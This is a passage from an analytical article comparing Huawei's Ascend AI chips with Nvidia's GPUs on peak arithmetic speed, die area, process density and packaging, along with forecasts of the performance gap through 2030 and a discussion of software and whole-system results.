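|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 13.5 | 2.0 | 6.75 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| FP8 | 5.0 | 1.03 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| FP16 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The remainder is largest at FP4 because Nvidia gave the B300 extra hardware for that format. The B300 is 5.4 times as fast at FP4 as at FP16, while the 950DT is only 3.7 times as fast, so FP16 is the better test of the basic design. On the logarithmic scale, area accounts for about half of the FP16 gap, density for 13 per cent and the remainder for 38 per cent.

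The remainder is probably a little too small. Nvidia's compute dies include I/O circuits that Huawei puts on separate dies, so the B300 has less room for arithmetic than its area suggests.

Density alone understates how much the better process helps Nvidia, because newer transistors also use less energy. The Atlas 350 and the GB200's GPU both draw 0.7 to 0.75 watts per square millimetre of compute die, but Nvidia's chip does almost three times as much FP16 arithmetic per watt. TSMC advertised its 5 nm process as using 30 per cent less power than its 7 nm process at the same speed. If N+3 is as efficient as that 7 nm process, better transistors alone would let Nvidia do 1.4 times as much arithmetic within the same power limit. Replacing the density factor of 1.2 with 1.4 raises the transistors' share of the FP16 gap from 13 per cent to about a quarter. N+3 may be less efficient than TSMC's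 7 nm process, in which case the share would be higher.

### How the gap may change

Epoch AI forecasts that the gap in peak speed per chip will grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027, based on 35 PFLOPS at FP4 for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 PFLOPS for Huawei's Ascend 950.

Huawei's figures imply almost the same gap. Xu said an Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's first Rubin rack. That rack has 72 packages with two dies each, which Nvidia counted as 144 GPUs at the time but now counts as 72. Huawei would use 114 times as many packages for 6.7 times the computing power, so each Nvidia package must be about 17 times as fast as a 950DT.

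The forecast does not account for Huawei's new schedule. AsiaOne reports the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, whereas Epoch AI's timetable still has systems with the 960 arriving at the end of that year. If the 960DT delivers its planned 4 PFLOPS, Rubin would be less than nine times as fast. The improvement would matter little at first if Huawei cannot get enough memory to make many 960DTs.

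The ratio will change as each company launches new chips. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to be 9 to 18 times as fast as the Ascend 960. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 38 PFLOPS, Rubin Ultra would be less than five times as fast as the Ascend 970, which is due late that year.

Huawei's lag behind Nvidia is steadier when measured in years. Epoch AI expects it to remain three to four years until at least 2030. It expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, four years before the 970.

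Doubling speed every year would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Nvidia's chips went from about 2 PFLOPS at FP8 with the H100 in 2022 to 35 PFLOPS at FP4 with Rubin in 2026, slightly more than doubling each year. Part of that gain came from halving the precision from 8 bits to 4, so Nvidia cannot easily repeat all of it. If Nvidia slows down and Huawei keeps to its schedule, the gap will shrink.

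### Why Nvidia gained more from the same methods

Nvidia also uses larger packages, number formats with fewer bits and new core designs. The table compares the two companies' progress in FP16 performance, starting from when their chips were similar in speed. It uses CSET's figure of 312 TFLOPS for the A100, which had a single die of just over 800 mm² made on TSMC's first 7 nm process.

| Factor at FP16 | Huawei, Ascend 910 (2019) to 950DT (2026) | Nvidia, A100 (2020) to B300 (2025) |
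|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.75 | 2.1 |
| Density | about 1.06 | about 1.5 |
| Clock, design and counting | about 1.15 | about 2.6 |
| Total gain | 2.1 | 8.0 |

Nvidia gained only slightly more than Huawei from area, much more from density, and most of all from clock and design. That last gain came partly from better transistors, because when each operation takes less energy, a designer can fit in more multipliers or run them faster before the chip gets too hot. A company with older transistors could copy Nvidia's design exactly and still not match its speed.

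Huawei had planned to combine better packaging with better transistors. The 2019 slides, from the year before it lost access to TSMC, show a future training chip with two compute dies, an I/O die, 12 stacks of HBM and extra cache stacked under the logic. Liao and colleagues explained that many chips on TSMC's N7+ had already reached the maximum die size, so Huawei would probably have moved to multi-die accelerators even without export controls. Like the planned chip, the 950DT has two compute dies, but it has only four HBM stacks and no announced stacked cache.

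Nvidia is still finding gains from design and packaging too. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia says its custom base dies for HBM will provide 30 per cent more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, the coming generation of memory, and free up 25 per cent more area on the compute die. Nvidia is also likely to stack logic two years before Huawei does so in an Ascend.

### Which gains Huawei can repeat

Huawei gained the most performance by going from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, but it can gain little more by cutting precision further. Models already lose accuracy at 4 bits per number, and another halving would leave 2.

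Huawei can again add more silicon to each chip, but this makes the chip faster without getting more computing power out of a wafer. CSET calculates that a wafer has room for about 120 of the original 910's dies or 143 of the 950's. If every die worked, the 910 wafer would deliver 31 PFLOPS at FP16 and the 950 wafer 39, only 27 per cent more, although each finished 950 is more than twice as fast as a 910. Because Huawei's supply of wafers is limited, it would gain more from a denser process than from a bigger package.

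The denser process may explain all of the improvement in FP16 performance per square millimetre since the Ascend 910C. Tom's Hardware lists the 910C at up to 800 TFLOPS, well above the 950DT, but the 910C has about 1,330 mm² of compute dies. The 950DT is 14 per cent faster per square millimetre. Its N+3 process is about 22 per cent denser than the 910C's N+2, so there is no sign of a further FP16 gain from the cores.

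Some of the 950's other improvements follow designs that competitors had already proved. Nvidia used SIMT in its GPUs long before Huawei did, MXFP4 is an open standard, and AMD had already moved I/O to separate dies. Copying a known solution is usually quicker and less risky than inventing one, but each copied solution gives only a one-time gain. Huawei also fixed a weakness in its own design by letting the Cube and vector units exchange data directly. HiF8, HiF4 and UnifiedBus are better evidence that Huawei can develop new ideas, though they have yet to show a large advantage in independent tests.

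Software may be the most repeatable source of progress. Epoch AI describes how Nvidia learns about problems from AI companies that push its chips to their limits, then fixes them in its software and next chip design. Chinese laboratories could help Huawei in the same way, especially because export controls leave them few alternatives. They also tend to publish their models and code, so Huawei could learn more from them than Nvidia learns from its secretive American customers. Epoch AI thinks this process is still at an early stage.

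### The case for judging whole systems

Peak speed per chip doesn't measure utilisation or scaling, which Huawei's supernodes are meant to improve. Huawei reportedly claims that supernodes raise model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) from 20 to 35 per cent in very large clusters. If so, that 1.75-fold gain would equal the whole increase in compute-die area since 2019.

Software can have an even larger effect. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which an Nvidia GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user. This nearly fivefold difference is as large as the FP16 gap between the B300 and the 950DT.

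DeepSeek's results for the 950DT are evidence that paper specifications can make Huawei's chips look worse than they are. If the unnamed rival chip was a Blackwell GPU, it was 3.0 times as fast as the 950DT in prefill and 2.4 times as fast in decode, and it generated 2.7 times as much revenue, even though its peak FP8 speed is about 4.8 times as high. Blackwell's larger area and denser transistors give it 2.6 times as many transistors, which could explain nearly all of the revenue difference. The two chips would then have generated about the same revenue per transistor on that workload.

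This result contradicts Epoch AI's view that the gap in practice is probably wider than on paper. But it comes from one company that had carefully tuned its model for Ascend, and few customers could do the same. Memory bandwidth also helps explain the result. The B300 has only twice as much as the 950DT, so Huawei should do relatively well in decode even with ordinary software. Huawei may keep this relative strength, since it plans 14.4 TB/s for the Ascend 970, while Epoch AI's central estimate for Rubin Ultra is 31 TB/s.

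Huawei's forecasts for its own supernodes are weaker evidence for the benefits of designing whole systems. Xu said the full Atlas 950 would have 26.5 times the inference performance of the older machine, which has 384 Ascend 910Cs. The Atlas 950 has 21.3 times as many chips, each with 1.25 times the memory bandwidth, so its total memory bandwidth is 26.7 times as high. More chips and faster memory therefore account for the entire gain.

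Xu forecast a 17-fold gain in training, less than the 21-fold increase in the number of chips. The machine's total FP16 peak rises about 15-fold, so utilisation might improve by 14 per cent. If the forecast assumes FP8 training, utilisation would fall. Both machines are supernodes, so this comparison cannot show how much a supernode gains over ordinary servers. It does suggest that enlarging a supernode this much mainly adds chips and gets little more from each one.

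### How far the Ascend example applies

The older Ascend chips are weak evidence of what a designer can do without foreign technology, because many 910Bs and 910Cs contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. The 950PR is probably the first chip in the current Ascend line that Huawei can make in large numbers from Chinese parts, but the 960DT may depend on foreign memory again.

Huawei also has customers who will pay for less efficient chips, because export controls keep Nvidia's best products out of China and demand exceeds supply. These sales let it recover the cost of large packages, optical networks and thousands of software engineers. A designer competing with Nvidia's B300 at market prices would struggle to sell a chip with several times less computing power per dollar.

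AI arithmetic suits these methods unusually well, because software can divide large matrix multiplications among many cores and dies. Graphics has the same advantage. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei gave the Kirin 9030's graphics processor 50 per cent more units and an 11 per cent higher clock, and it became 70 per cent faster in one benchmark. Ordinary programs often have to run their steps in order, so they depend on the speed of a single core. Apple's M5 has a core 2.7 times as fast as the Kirin's best, and Huawei cannot close that gap by adding cores or dies.
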